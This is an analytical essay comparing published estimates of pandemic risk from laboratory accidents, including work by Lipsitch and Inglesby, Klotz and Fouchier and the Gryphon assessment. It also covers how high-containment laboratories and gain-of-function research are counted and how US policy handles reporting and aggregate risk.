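Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, extended the calculation to estimate deaths. They put the chance of global spread at 5% to 60%, which gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

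That range is wide because a small outbreak can easily die out by chance. Even if each case infects 1.5 other people on average, the first infected worker may infect nobody. This is more likely if a few people do most of the spreading, because the first case is probably not one of them. With an average of 1.5, a graph drawn for SARS gives about a 40% chance of a large epidemic if people differ little in how many others they infect, and about 10% if they differ a lot. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) instead simulated an escape in a model population resembling that of the Netherlands. Lipsitch and Inglesby took from this work a 10 to 20% chance that the virus would escape control.

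To estimate the death toll, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38% of about 7 billion people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. Their article gave the result as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but these inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected the range to between 20 million and 1.6 billion. The expected toll is then 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. The upper figure combines the worst value at every step, so it is an unlikely extreme. The uncorrected figures still circulate, for instance in a passage that Selgelid quotes.

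Lipsitch and Inglesby also used a record from the laboratories of the NIH infectious-disease institute. Workers there had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work between 1982 and 2003, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. A laboratory with five full-time workers would therefore have about a 5% chance of an infection each year, 25 times the rate in the select-agent record.

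They called their calculation illustrative and gave reasons why it might be too high. Most of this research takes place in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories, workers may have vaccines and antiviral drugs, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread well between people. But the calculation could also be too low. The four infections all happened at BSL-3, while the 2,044 laboratory-years include BSL-2 and BSL-4. If only half of those years were at BSL-3, the rate at BSL-3 would be 0.4%. Laboratories in countries with looser standards might also have more accidents.

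The infection rate is also uncertain because it is based on only four events. Even if the record were complete and all the laboratories were alike, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.5% a year. Over 100 laboratory-years, the chance of at least one infection could be between 5% and 39%. If the chance of an infection spreading is 5 to 60%, the chance of a pandemic would be between about 0.3% and 26%.

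### A worst case from Kansas

Lynn Klotz, a physical biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, has published several estimates of the total risk. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (2014), Klotz and Sylvester started from the same 0.2% and found an 18% chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories over ten years. They counted an infection as an escape if nobody detected or reported it at the time, because the worker could then carry it home.

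Their worst case used a rate of 2.4% a year, which raises the chance of at least one escape to 91%. They multiplied this by a 30% chance that an infection leads to a pandemic and got a 27% chance of a pandemic.

That multiplication understates the worst case because it allows for only one escape. At an escape rate of 2.4% per laboratory per year, 100 laboratory-years would bring 2.4 escapes on average. If each had a 30% chance of starting a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 51%. Allowing for only one escape can leave out half the risk when escapes are common, though it makes little difference when they are rare.

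The 2.4% came from plans for the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility, a livestock disease laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas. According to Klotz and Sylvester, the Department of Homeland Security's first assessment implied about a 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection during the facility's 50-year life, with an economic cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. A National Research Council committee that reviewed the assessment thought the risks and costs could well be significantly higher.

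The department then revised its estimate to 0.11% over the 50 years, which makes the yearly risk about 1,000 times lower. A better design might explain part of the drop, but the committee objected to the method. It thought the department had relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates", underestimated how much infectious material could escape, and mishandled how one failure makes another more likely. Klotz and Sylvester trusted the committee more than the department because the committee had no stake in the project.

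Their distrust of the revised figure is reasonable, but the original 2.4% is a poor guide to the risk from influenza laboratories. Foot-and-mouth virus rarely infects people, and it spreads so easily among cattle that a release could cause an outbreak without any worker falling ill. The Kansas case is better evidence of how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. The same department's estimates for the same planned building differed by a factor of 1,000, and its assumptions about human error were among the main points in dispute.

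### Two accident records that disagree

*The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise* (Klotz, 2019) used a longer record and tried to count the institutions doing the most worrying influenza research. A search of papers from 2012 to November 2018 found 14 institutions that had worked with bird flu viruses able to spread between mammals, or with past pandemic strains to which few people are now immune. Klotz considered this a minimum because the search would miss unpublished work and perhaps some papers in Asian languages.

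The select-agent reports for 2003 to 2017 included ten infections that had clearly gone undetected or unreported, and four more that might have. Over 4,067 institution-years, that is a rate of 0.25 to 0.34% per institution per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape from 14 institutions over five years is 16 to 21%.

An estimate based on a second set of records was much higher. Klotz used a freedom-of-information request to obtain 187 incident reports sent to the NIH, and found 13 such infections between 2004 and 2017. The rate was 1.6 to 2.8% a year, which implies a 68 to 87% chance of an escape over five years.

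Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% interval for the select-agent rate runs from about 0.12% to 0.45% counting only the clear cases, or up to 0.58% including the doubtful ones. The interval for the lower NIH rate starts at about 0.85%. Klotz calls the gap a mystery but suggests that people may take more care with select agents, whose rules the FBI helps enforce. Four of the 13 NIH infections were latent tuberculosis, in which the person is not ill or contagious. Without those four, the lower NIH rate would still be about 1.1%.

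The way Klotz counted institution-years probably explains some of the rest. Klotz calculated the higher NIH rate by counting each institution only from its first report, which for many was of an infection, and the lower rate by assuming that all 58 reporting institutions had been working since 2004. Both rates leave out institutions that never reported anything, including any that had no accidents, so both are likely to be too high. The select-agent record is a better basis for an estimate because registration gives a proper count of institutions. However, one registered institution may contain several laboratories, so the risk for a single laboratory could be lower than 0.25%.

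Klotz used the select-agent figures and assumed a 15% chance that an escape starts a pandemic, which gives about a 2.5% chance of a pandemic over five years. Klotz supported the 15% partly by misreading Merler and colleagues. Klotz took their range of 5 to 15% as the chance of a pandemic, but in the passage that Klotz and Sylvester had quoted in 2014, it is the chance that nobody detects the escape. The mistake matters little, because 15% is also in the middle of the range that Lipsitch and Inglesby drew from the same simulation.

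If the virus infected 15% of the world's population and killed 2% of those infected, about 23 million people would die, and each institution would be responsible for about 8,700 expected deaths a year. If the virus killed only as many people as an ordinary influenza season, the expected deaths per institution would fall to 109 a year. Klotz argues that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects that might kill 100 people a year.

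### Fouchier's 33 billion years

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, a January 2015 reply to Lipsitch and Inglesby, Fouchier argued that accident rates from ordinary BSL-3 laboratories do not apply to his own in Rotterdam. There, the virus stays inside airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, kept at low air pressure so that any leak draws air inward. Staff work in pairs when handling animals. The laboratory vaccinates staff against H5N1, and after any possible exposure it treats them with an antiviral drug and quarantines them.

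Fouchier noted that none of the 11 infections in the American record involved a virus. He therefore put the infection rate for viruses below one in 70,000 worker-years, and reduced it further for each safeguard. The table shows how much each step lowers the risk, starting from the figure that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

| Fouchier's step | Risk divided by |
|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, and only ten workers | about 14 |
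| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination | about 3 |
| Antiviral drug after exposure | 5 |
| Infected worker sheds less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 |

Together these steps divide the risk by about 40 million. Fouchier concluded that a laboratory infection would occur less than once in a million years and would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. He called this risk negligible, since the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

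The first four steps reduce the chance of an infection by a factor of about 2,000, and the last three reduce the chance that it spreads by a factor of 20,000. Most of the gap therefore comes from what happens after someone is infected, especially virus shedding and quarantine, which each contribute a factor of 100.

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to almost every step. They pointed out that when no events are recorded, the 95% interval for the rate extends to about three divided by the number of laboratory-years, so seeing no viral infections does not prove that the rate is below one divided by that number. Even with all 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit would be 0.15%, not much lower than the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. The correct limit would be higher, because many of those years involved work on bacteria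 or at other biosafety levels.

Lipsitch and Inglesby list laboratory accidents with viruses in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan. According to *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, an article in the science magazine Undark, SARS viruses alone have escaped from laboratories at least five times in about 20 years.

Another objection is that Fouchier counted some safeguards twice. Many workers in the American record had vaccines or prompt treatment, so the 0.2% figure already reflects most of the benefit of both. As for virus shedding, Lipsitch and Inglesby used clinical data to estimate that vaccination and treatment would make a worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times.

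Quarantine works only if someone notices the exposure. One speaker in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), a workshop summary, said that only about 20% of laboratory-acquired infections have a recognised cause. If quarantine stopped all of those infections from spreading but none of the others, it would reduce the risk by a factor of 1.25. Fouchier's laboratory monitors its equipment electronically and probably notices more exposures than most. But even if it noticed 90% of infections in time, quarantine could not reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten. A worker whose exposure went unnoticed would also receive no antiviral drug, so these safeguards can fail together, and multiplying their effects as if they were independent makes the risk look too small.

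Some accidents would bypass the safeguards completely. In 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had three incidents in which infectious material left high-containment laboratories because staff wrongly thought it was harmless or did not know it contained a dangerous virus. The airtight cabinets would not protect workers who received such a sample, and those workers might not be vaccinated.

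Fouchier's claim that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread less well among people is plausible, but it also implies that ferrets are less useful for identifying which wild strains are dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a hypothetical case in which only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains are dangerous to humans. The risk would be a quarter as large, but health officials who used the results to look for threatening strains would be looking for the wrong virus three times out of four.

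They also apply a more general argument from Toby Ord and colleagues, that when a model predicts an extremely low risk, the chance that the model is wrong can be much larger than the risk it predicts. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's model is wrong and that the true risk is 0.01% a year, the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

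Some evidence supports Fouchier. He wrote that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. According to the National Academies summary, American institutions reported 3,780 potential exposures to select agents between 2005 and 2012, but only ten infections and no spread to the public. However, all the infections Klotz counted in that record were bacterial, mostly from bacteria that rarely pass between people, so their failure to spread is weak evidence about influenza. SARS did spread in 2004, when two researchers in China handled samples in which the virus was still alive. They infected other people, and one person died.

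Fouchier wrote that more than a century of influenza research had produced no recorded releases. Lipsitch and Galvani cited the return of an influenza strain in 1977 as a probable laboratory accident. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened that year, and that laboratories then had much weaker containment.

The Rotterdam laboratory may well be safer than an average BSL-3 laboratory, perhaps much safer, but nobody has measured by how much. The estimate of 33 billion years depends on safeguards working almost perfectly and never failing together from a shared cause. It also leaves out theft, which could easily be more likely than the accidents those safeguards would fail to prevent.

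### From one careful laboratory to thirty

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, objected instead that the risk of one laboratory is the wrong thing to calculate. Klotz assumed that 30 laboratories would do such work for ten years. The chance of at least one escape is then 45% at the CDC rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year, 5.8% at a tenth of that rate, and 0.03% at Fouchier's rate of one in a million.

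Klotz considered even a 0.03% chance of an escape over the decade too high. If an escape has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic, and the pandemic would kill 140 million people, the expected number of deaths is 4,200 over the decade, or 14 per laboratory each year.

In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier answered that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories had worked on airborne transmission of bird flu, all of them with rigorous safety practices. He also pointed out that Klotz had accepted his infection rate but not his estimate of the chance of spread, using one in ten instead of Fouchier's figure of about one in 100,000. This disagreement about spread affects the total far more than the number of laboratories does. With Fouchier's figure, the 4,200 expected deaths fall to fewer than one even with 30 laboratories, and the total would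 stay tiny for any realistic number of them. If Klotz were right about spread, even the safest laboratories in the world could together pose a serious risk.

Klotz also showed that an event with a yearly chance of one in a million has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million years. Fouchier took this to mean that Klotz was assuming a million years of research. Klotz wrote in a later letter that Fouchier had misunderstood the method.

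Fouchier conceded that the factor of ten for his laboratory's extra safety measures is an assumption that needs further analysis, and that vaccines are not readily available for some of the bird flu viruses used in such studies. He also conceded that biosafety measures cannot prevent someone from deliberately removing a virus, although he said his laboratory had other security measures for that.

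### The Gryphon assessment

Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for an assessment by people without a stake in the result. The US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 and commissioned a study from Gryphon Scientific, a research and consulting company. The company finished its report in 2016.

Gryphon estimated the chance of various mishaps and simulated how they might combine to release a virus, instead of simply dividing past infections by laboratory-years. According to Undark, Gryphon expected an accidental infection in an American influenza or coronavirus laboratory once every three to 8.5 years, with about a 1 in 250 chance that the infection would lead to a global pandemic. These figures imply a pandemic about once every 750 to 2,100 years, or a risk of roughly 0.05 to 0.13% a year for all those laboratories combined.

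Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, give a wider range from the same report, 0.002 to 0.1% a year for accidents in the United States. They doubled it to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon had found to be about as serious a risk as accidents, then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of the relevant research is American. This gives a worldwide risk of 0.016 to 0.8% a year. At the upper end, the chance of a pandemic over 50 years would be about one in three.

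Gryphon's numbers imply a much lower risk for a small programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) used them to calculate a 1.8 in 100,000 chance that ten laboratories working for ten years on bird flu that spreads between mammals would cause a pandemic. This estimate may be so low partly because it covers a different kind of work from the national figures.

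Converting the other estimates to ten laboratories over ten years makes them easier to compare.

| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester, worst case | 51% (27% by their own method) |
| Klotz, with NIH incident reports | 21–35% |
| Klotz, with select-agent reports | 4–5% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1–10% |
| Gryphon's numbers, as the Center for Arms Control used them | 0.0018% |
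| Fouchier | at most 0.0000003% |

Three of the four higher estimates divide past infections by years of work, while the worst case takes its rate from the first Kansas assessment. All four assume that between 5% and 60% of infections would spread widely. The two lowest estimates take more account of safeguards in particular laboratories. Historical rates include failures that nobody would have thought to model, but they come mostly from other pathogens and other kinds of laboratory. A model can describe the laboratory in question but tends to leave out such failures. This gives some reason to expect the true risk to lie between the two groups of estimates, but they are too far apart for this to narrow it down much.

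### Are the numbers worth having?

Gryphon doubted that anyone could estimate the absolute risk accurately. It had too little data on how often people make mistakes in laboratories, and the United States had no comprehensive system for recording accidents and near misses. Rocco Casagrande, who co-wrote the report, told Undark that the team discussed absolute risk only because it had to, and did so to explain why it was a bad idea. The report focused on relative risk, such as whether changing a particular property of a virus makes an accident more dangerous than the same accident with the natural strain.

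Gryphon took its human error rates from transport, the chemical industry and nuclear power. Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, objected that laboratories' own incident reports were good enough to use instead. Human error was the reported cause of 79% of select-agent incidents from 2009 to 2015 and 67% of the incidents in a set of NIH reports. These figures support Klotz's argument that better buildings will not prevent most accidents. But Gryphon needed to know how often a person makes a mistake in a given task, which can't be calculated from the share of accidents due to mistakes. If workers made a tenth as many mistakes and equipment failed a tenth as often, there would be far fewer accidents, but the share due to human error would be the same.

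Other critics think formal risk estimates can do harm. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk-analysis expert who advised on the American review, told Undark that Gryphon had done a conscientious job. But he thought the result looked authoritative without showing readers what to do with the numbers, and was too long and complex for anyone to check. Daniel Rozell, who has written a book on risk analysis and science policy, said that informed and reasonable people can reach completely different conclusions from the same data because the calculations contain so many assumptions. Casagrande accepted part of this criticism. He compared the report to the Bible, in which people could find support for whatever they already believed, and wondered whether a two-page report might have worked better.

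Their criticism is strongest against single figures without a range, such as 27% or 33 billion years. Critics could find the mistaken death toll and Fouchier's factors of 100 only because the authors had shown their steps, so the criticism is a weaker argument against publishing the calculation. Without numbers, reviewers would still have to decide whether the risk was acceptable, and their assumptions would be harder to see.

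Relative estimates can avoid some of these problems, since an error that affects two experiments equally cancels out when a reviewer compares them. They can help a funder choose the safer of two projects, but they cannot show whether 14 laboratories, or 30, are too many, because that depends on each laboratory's absolute risk.

Better data could narrow the range. None of the estimates here uses accident records from after 2017. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish its accident figures by biosafety level, so that analysts could divide BSL-3 infections by BSL-3 laboratory-years. Casagrande's team later began observing people at work in clinical settings and simulators and counting how often they spilled things or forgot to wash their hands. These counts could replace the error rates Gryphon borrowed from other industries. Casagrande warned that such studies would probably miss the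 rarest and most serious mistakes, such as traveling after being told to stay home because of a possible exposure.

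## Can laboratory-years be counted across institutions and countries?

An analyst who knew the accident rate exactly would still have to multiply it by the number of laboratory-years to get the expected number of accidents, and nobody keeps a complete list of the laboratories. To count laboratory-years, the analyst has to decide which work qualifies, then find out how many laboratories do it, for how much of each year and with what containment. The analyst also needs to know how many accidents those laboratories have, because a rate from one kind of laboratory can be badly wrong for another.

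The count depends most on which work qualifies. A census by Muluneh and colleagues, cited in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026), found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* counts 55 operating laboratories that call themselves BSL-3+, meaning BSL-3 with extra precautions for especially risky work. Klotz's search of scientific papers found only 14 institutions working with the most worrying influenza strains. The table applies Lipsitch and Inglesby's pandemic risk of 0.01 to 0.1% per laboratory-year to each count.

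| What the analyst counts | Number | Chance of at least one pandemic in a year |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-3 laboratories in the census | 3,515 | 30–97% |
| Operating BSL-3+ laboratories | 55 | 0.5–5% |
| Institutions in Klotz's search | 14 | 0.14–1.4% |

The figures for all BSL-3 laboratories cannot be right, since even the lower one would mean a pandemic from a laboratory about every three years. Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated their rate for laboratories that work with deadly, airborne influenza, and most BSL-3 laboratories do not do this work. Merler and colleagues pointed out in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* that many are in hospitals. But Klotz's 14 institutions are too narrow a group for a worldwide total, because they would not include a laboratory that enhanced a coronavirus or one that never published.

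The analyst must also count the same unit that the accident rate is based on. The infection rate of 0.2% a year came from an average of 292 registered American institutions. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reports that 1,495 BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories were registered with the same federal programme in 2010, or about five per institution. Multiplying the rate by 292 institutions gives about 0.6 infections a year, which matches the record, but multiplying it by 1,495 laboratories gives about three.

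A list of laboratories also can't show how much of the year each one does dangerous work. A laboratory that handles a dangerous strain for six weeks a year does less than a full laboratory-year of such work.

### Lists of high-containment laboratories

The most detailed public list comes from Global BioLabs, a project led by the biosecurity researchers Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz. The team collected names from earlier studies, read the institutions' websites, searched the literature, contacted the laboratories and asked an international group of experts to review the results. By early 2023 they had identified 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries, ten more than in 2021. Of these, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned.

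The list includes 13 defence laboratories and two private ones, but the team depended on what institutions had published or were willing to confirm, so a secret laboratory would probably be missing. The laboratories also vary greatly in size. Of the 46 whose floor space King's College London could establish, 22 were smaller than 200 square metres and nine were larger than 1,000.

Other BSL-4 totals are very different. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, the World Health Organization reported 43 laboratories, while Muluneh and colleagues found 110 in 34 countries. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) found operating BSL-4 laboratories in 19 countries and Taiwan. Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting planned laboratories, or from counting several units at one site separately. In 2008, for example, the Federation of American Scientists listed 12 BSL-4 laboratories in the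 United States and GAO listed five. Three of the 12 were under construction and two were unconfirmed, which accounts for most of the gap.

BSL-4 laboratories are a poor guide to pandemic risk because the ferret experiments took place in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories. Global BioLabs found 57 laboratories that call themselves BSL-3+, including one under construction and one planned. They most commonly study highly pathogenic bird flu. This is probably the best existing list for estimating pandemic risk, but it has two serious weaknesses. No international guidance defines BSL-3+, so a laboratory with the same equipment may not use the name. The list also shows what a laboratory is equipped to do rather than the work it does, and many of those that handle bird flu may only diagnose it or test vaccines.

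Governments do not have to declare BSL-3+ laboratories to anyone abroad. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to declare their BSL-4 laboratories every year, but the agreement is not legally binding and many members do not do so. This may be why RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025) describes BSL-4 laboratories as having no international reporting requirement.

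The census count of 3,515 ordinary BSL-3 laboratories may well be too low. The census places 47% of them, about 1,660, in the United States. That is only slightly more than the 1,495 high-containment laboratories on the federal register in 2010. GAO considered the register an incomplete count because laboratories that hold no select agents do not have to register.

Gaps in these lists can carry over into risk models. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* ranks countries by their potential for a laboratory leak, which it calculates by multiplying the total floor area of a country's BSL-3+ and BSL-4 laboratories by a score for its biosafety and biosecurity rules. Where a laboratory's area was unknown, the model used the average for BSL-4 laboratories, even for BSL-3+ laboratories. Many of its inputs are therefore guesses. Floor area is also a doubtful measure of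 risk, since a small room can hold a very dangerous virus.

The same paper probably misreads a count of BSL-3 laboratories. It compares the 55 operating BSL-3+ laboratories with 57 BSL-3 locations, a figure it attributes to *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It calls the similarity suspicious because ordinary BSL-3 laboratories should be far more common. But according to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, CSET found BSL-3 laboratories in 57 countries. Eight of those countries had more than ten institutions each, which makes at least 88 institutions in those eight alone.

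### Counts of published experiments

Another approach is to count experiments instead of buildings. In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023), also from CSET, Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues looked for papers in which scientists had altered a pathogen's ability to cause disease. They used subject labels in PubMed, a database of about 37 million biomedical papers, to select 159,227 candidates. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to recognise the relevant ones. It found about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022.

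Specialists who checked samples by hand estimated that 58% of the papers the classifier selected were relevant and that it had found 80% of all the relevant candidates. It is unclear from the brief whether the 7,000 papers are everything the classifier selected or only the relevant ones. If they are everything it selected, about 4,100 are relevant, and adding those it missed gives a total of about 5,100. If they are only the relevant ones, the total is about 8,750.

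Very few of these experiments could have started a pandemic. The study covers all pathogens and includes loss-of-function research, which weakens pathogens and appeared in more papers than gain-of-function research. The specialists closely examined 488 relevant papers. About 68% involved pathogens normally handled at BSL-2 or a slightly stricter version of it, 25% involved BSL-3 pathogens, and fewer than 1% involved BSL-4 pathogens. Only about 2% involved infecting ferrets. That would be around 140 of the 7,000 papers, but this estimate is based on roughly ten papers in the sample.

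Given the large share at BSL-2, a list of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories would miss most laboratories that alter pathogens. Most of these omissions matter little, but some BSL-2 experiments could give a familiar virus a dangerous new property. Schuerger and colleagues point out that researchers cannot always predict whether a change will strengthen or weaken a pathogen.

The count leaves out papers not in English and unpublished research, including confidential industrial work. Secret military research would also be missing. The reported shares of 53% for the United States and 21% for China therefore describe English-language publishing, and China's share of the research itself could be higher.

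Converting papers into laboratory-years would introduce more errors. One laboratory may publish five papers in a year, while another publishes one after three years of work. About 67% of the papers involved more than one institution, and authors' addresses do not show which institution handled the pathogen. Papers also appear long after the experiments, so they can help estimate past risk but are poor for monitoring present risk.

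### Responsibility for the American total

Governments could ask laboratories for this information directly. GAO has been urging the United States to do something similar since 2009, when *High-Containment Laboratories* recommended that the National Security Advisor put a single body in charge of regularly evaluating the country's high-containment laboratories. The body would determine how many existed, how many were needed and the aggregate risk from their expansion.

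The National Security Advisor's staff rejected the idea as "not in the best interests of U.S. national security" and did not explain further when GAO asked for their criteria. GAO lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented.

GAO then turned to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which later approved the 2026 policy. Its officials considered a government-wide evaluation of laboratories too broad and cumbersome. They also denied that the number of laboratories had grown or that growth had increased the overall risk. GAO answered that the number of registered laboratories had risen from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010. It defended the claim about risk using probability theory, with the same reasoning as the accumulation formula.

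That reasoning is correct if the new laboratories add to the existing ones, but GAO went too far in writing that more laboratories "necessarily" increase the aggregate risk. If twenty new laboratories, each with a 0.05% yearly chance of an infection, replaced ten old ones with a 0.2% chance each, the expected number of infections would fall by half. Settling the dispute would require measuring accident rates and workloads, which the rejected body would have done.

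GAO also narrowed its recommendation in the 2013 report. It asked the White House office to assess national needs for biodefence research, including whether there were enough suitable laboratories, but no longer asked anyone to determine the aggregate risk. The office agreed to this version. In 2017 testimony to Congress, also titled *High-Containment Laboratories*, GAO repeated its finding that no federal agency knew how many such laboratories the country had or what their aggregate risk was.

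*Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* proposes an agency that would keep a national register of all BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, inspect them and run a central system for reporting incidents. The agency would know how many laboratories and accidents there were, so it could calculate an accident rate for each kind of laboratory. It would still need to record which experiments each laboratory was doing.

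### What an official could add up under the 2026 policy

The 2026 policy would give the federal government much more information about projects, though it doesn't create a register of laboratories. Agencies must send researchers' positive and negative attestations to the new review body and to the Office of Management and Budget. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations. Each agency must also report every year to the White House science office, the National Security Advisor and the Office of Management and Budget on the projects the body has reviewed.

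Universities and companies that receive federal life-science money must also report their privately funded work each year if it falls into the prohibited or the "potential" class. They send these reports to their main federal funder, which includes them in its annual report. The budget office would therefore receive both the attestations and the reports of private work, and may have more complete information than the review body. Outsiders would see much less, because the U.S. government will treat reports of private work as confidential business information where appropriate.

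The policy allows the review body to randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but doesn't require it to audit any. Random audits would help with counting as well as enforcement, because the body could use them to estimate how many projects should have been flagged but weren't. Suppose researchers submit 20,000 negative attestations and the body audits 5,000 of them. If it finds ten that should have been positive, there are probably about 40 among all 20,000, with a 95% range of roughly 20 to 70. Auditing only the most suspicious attestations might catch more offenders, but the body couldn't use the results to make this estimate.

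With these records, an official could count the flagged projects at every institution that takes federal life-science money and estimate how many others had escaped notice. The count would omit companies and institutes that take no such money. Converting it into a risk would also be hard, because the risk-benefit assessments need not include a probability, and two universities could describe the same danger in different terms. The policy also does not require institutions to report hours of work or the number of accidents.

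The policy sets no limit on the total and gives nobody the task of calculating it. But the agencies' annual reports must include any recommendations for changing how reviewers assess risks and benefits, so an agency could use its report to propose a standard form with a probability and a duration for each project. Without such a form, the government would know how many projects it had approved but not whether a few of them were more dangerous than all the others combined.

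In 2025, NIH searched its own grants for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and suspended about 40 projects. It did not calculate their combined risk, or the risk of the grants it left alone. The number of suspended projects would be a poor basis for such a calculation, because about half were on tuberculosis and Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate is for influenza laboratories. At that rate, 40 influenza laboratories would together have a 0.4 to 4% chance of causing a pandemic each year.

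### Accidents that laboratories need not report

Comparing accident rates between countries is even harder than comparing numbers of laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues think the true number of laboratory accidents is probably higher than the recorded number, because there is no mandatory reporting system across countries and often no penalty for not reporting accidents. They cite a study that found 309 infections and escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal.

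That is about 14 a year for the whole world. Merler and colleagues counted 639 reports of possible releases of select agents in the United States alone between 2004 and 2010, or about 91 a year. Only 11 of the American reports involved an infection, so the two figures measure different things, but they show how much the number of known incidents depends on whether laboratories have to report them and on what counts as an incident. Asking laboratories directly can also reveal many infections. In 1949, when containment was much poorer, Sulkin and Pike sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories and learned of 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal.

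A country with no reported accidents may have safe laboratories or may not be recording its accidents. Dividing reported accidents by laboratory-years would therefore make countries that report honestly look the most dangerous, and rewarding a low rate would give laboratories a reason to report less.

An analyst who has no reliable figures for a country might adjust the American rate for the strictness of that country's rules, but would also need to know whether the rules are enforced. GAO compared the written rules of ten other G20 members with American guidance and found that those of Australia, Canada and China included most of the extra American precautions for high-risk work. It did not examine whether any government enforced its rules, so the comparison cannot show whether laboratories in those countries have as few accidents as American ones. Many other countries have few rules to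 compare. Of the 34 African countries that reported at least one BSL-3 laboratory, 32 had no biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training, according to Garbuglia and colleagues.

The pandemic agreement that the World Health Assembly adopted in 2025 will do little to fill these gaps. RAND found only two references in it to managing biological risks in laboratories.

American records may improve sooner. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited opinions on a draft policy that would extend its biosafety rules from research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material to all biological hazards. Under the present rules, NIH may never learn of a worker who catches an unmodified strain. The wider scope and the proposed duty to report every laboratory-acquired infection would give analysts a better count of accidents. Reported accidents would also rise at first, even if laboratories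 were no less safe.

### Does restricted work move elsewhere?

A common objection to restrictions is that they only move dangerous research to another country, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. If so, the American total would fall while the world's total stayed the same or rose, and officials who counted only American projects would mistake the drop for success.

The share of work that must move abroad to cancel a restriction's benefit depends on how safe the foreign laboratories are. Suppose a country closes some laboratories, and the foreign laboratories that take over part of their work are three times as likely to have an accident. The restriction still lowers the world's risk if less than a third of the work moves. If the foreign laboratories are equally safe, it lowers the risk unless all of the work moves. The objection that work will move abroad is therefore strong only if a large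 share of it moves or if the foreign laboratories are much less safe.

Researchers have moved work because of safety rules before. In 1978, a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert went to Porton Down, a British military site, to try to clone the human insulin gene, because American rules required the highest level of containment and the team could not readily get it at home. In that case the rules achieved their purpose, since the work went to a laboratory with the required containment. One insulin experiment is also weak evidence of how often researchers would move work on dangerous viruses, or where they would take it.

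There is no good measurement of displacement for gain-of-function research. The growth of high-containment laboratories in Asia does not show whether research has moved there. Most of the BSL-4 laboratories announced after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic are to be built in Asia, but King's College London links that growth to the pandemic. The plans were also public by early 2023, more than two years before the United States began suspending projects under its present restrictions. The new laboratories could still take in displaced work later, whatever their original purpose.

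International collaboration can make it easier for researchers to move experiments abroad. Schuerger and colleagues found that American institutions worked with Chinese ones more often than with those of any other country. A team that lost American funding might leave the experiments to a foreign partner that already had the staff and the virus. The 2026 policy prevents federal money from funding the work in countries of concern, but it cannot stop another government or a private funder from paying for it. Losing an American partner could also end a project if that partner had supplied most of the money or skill.

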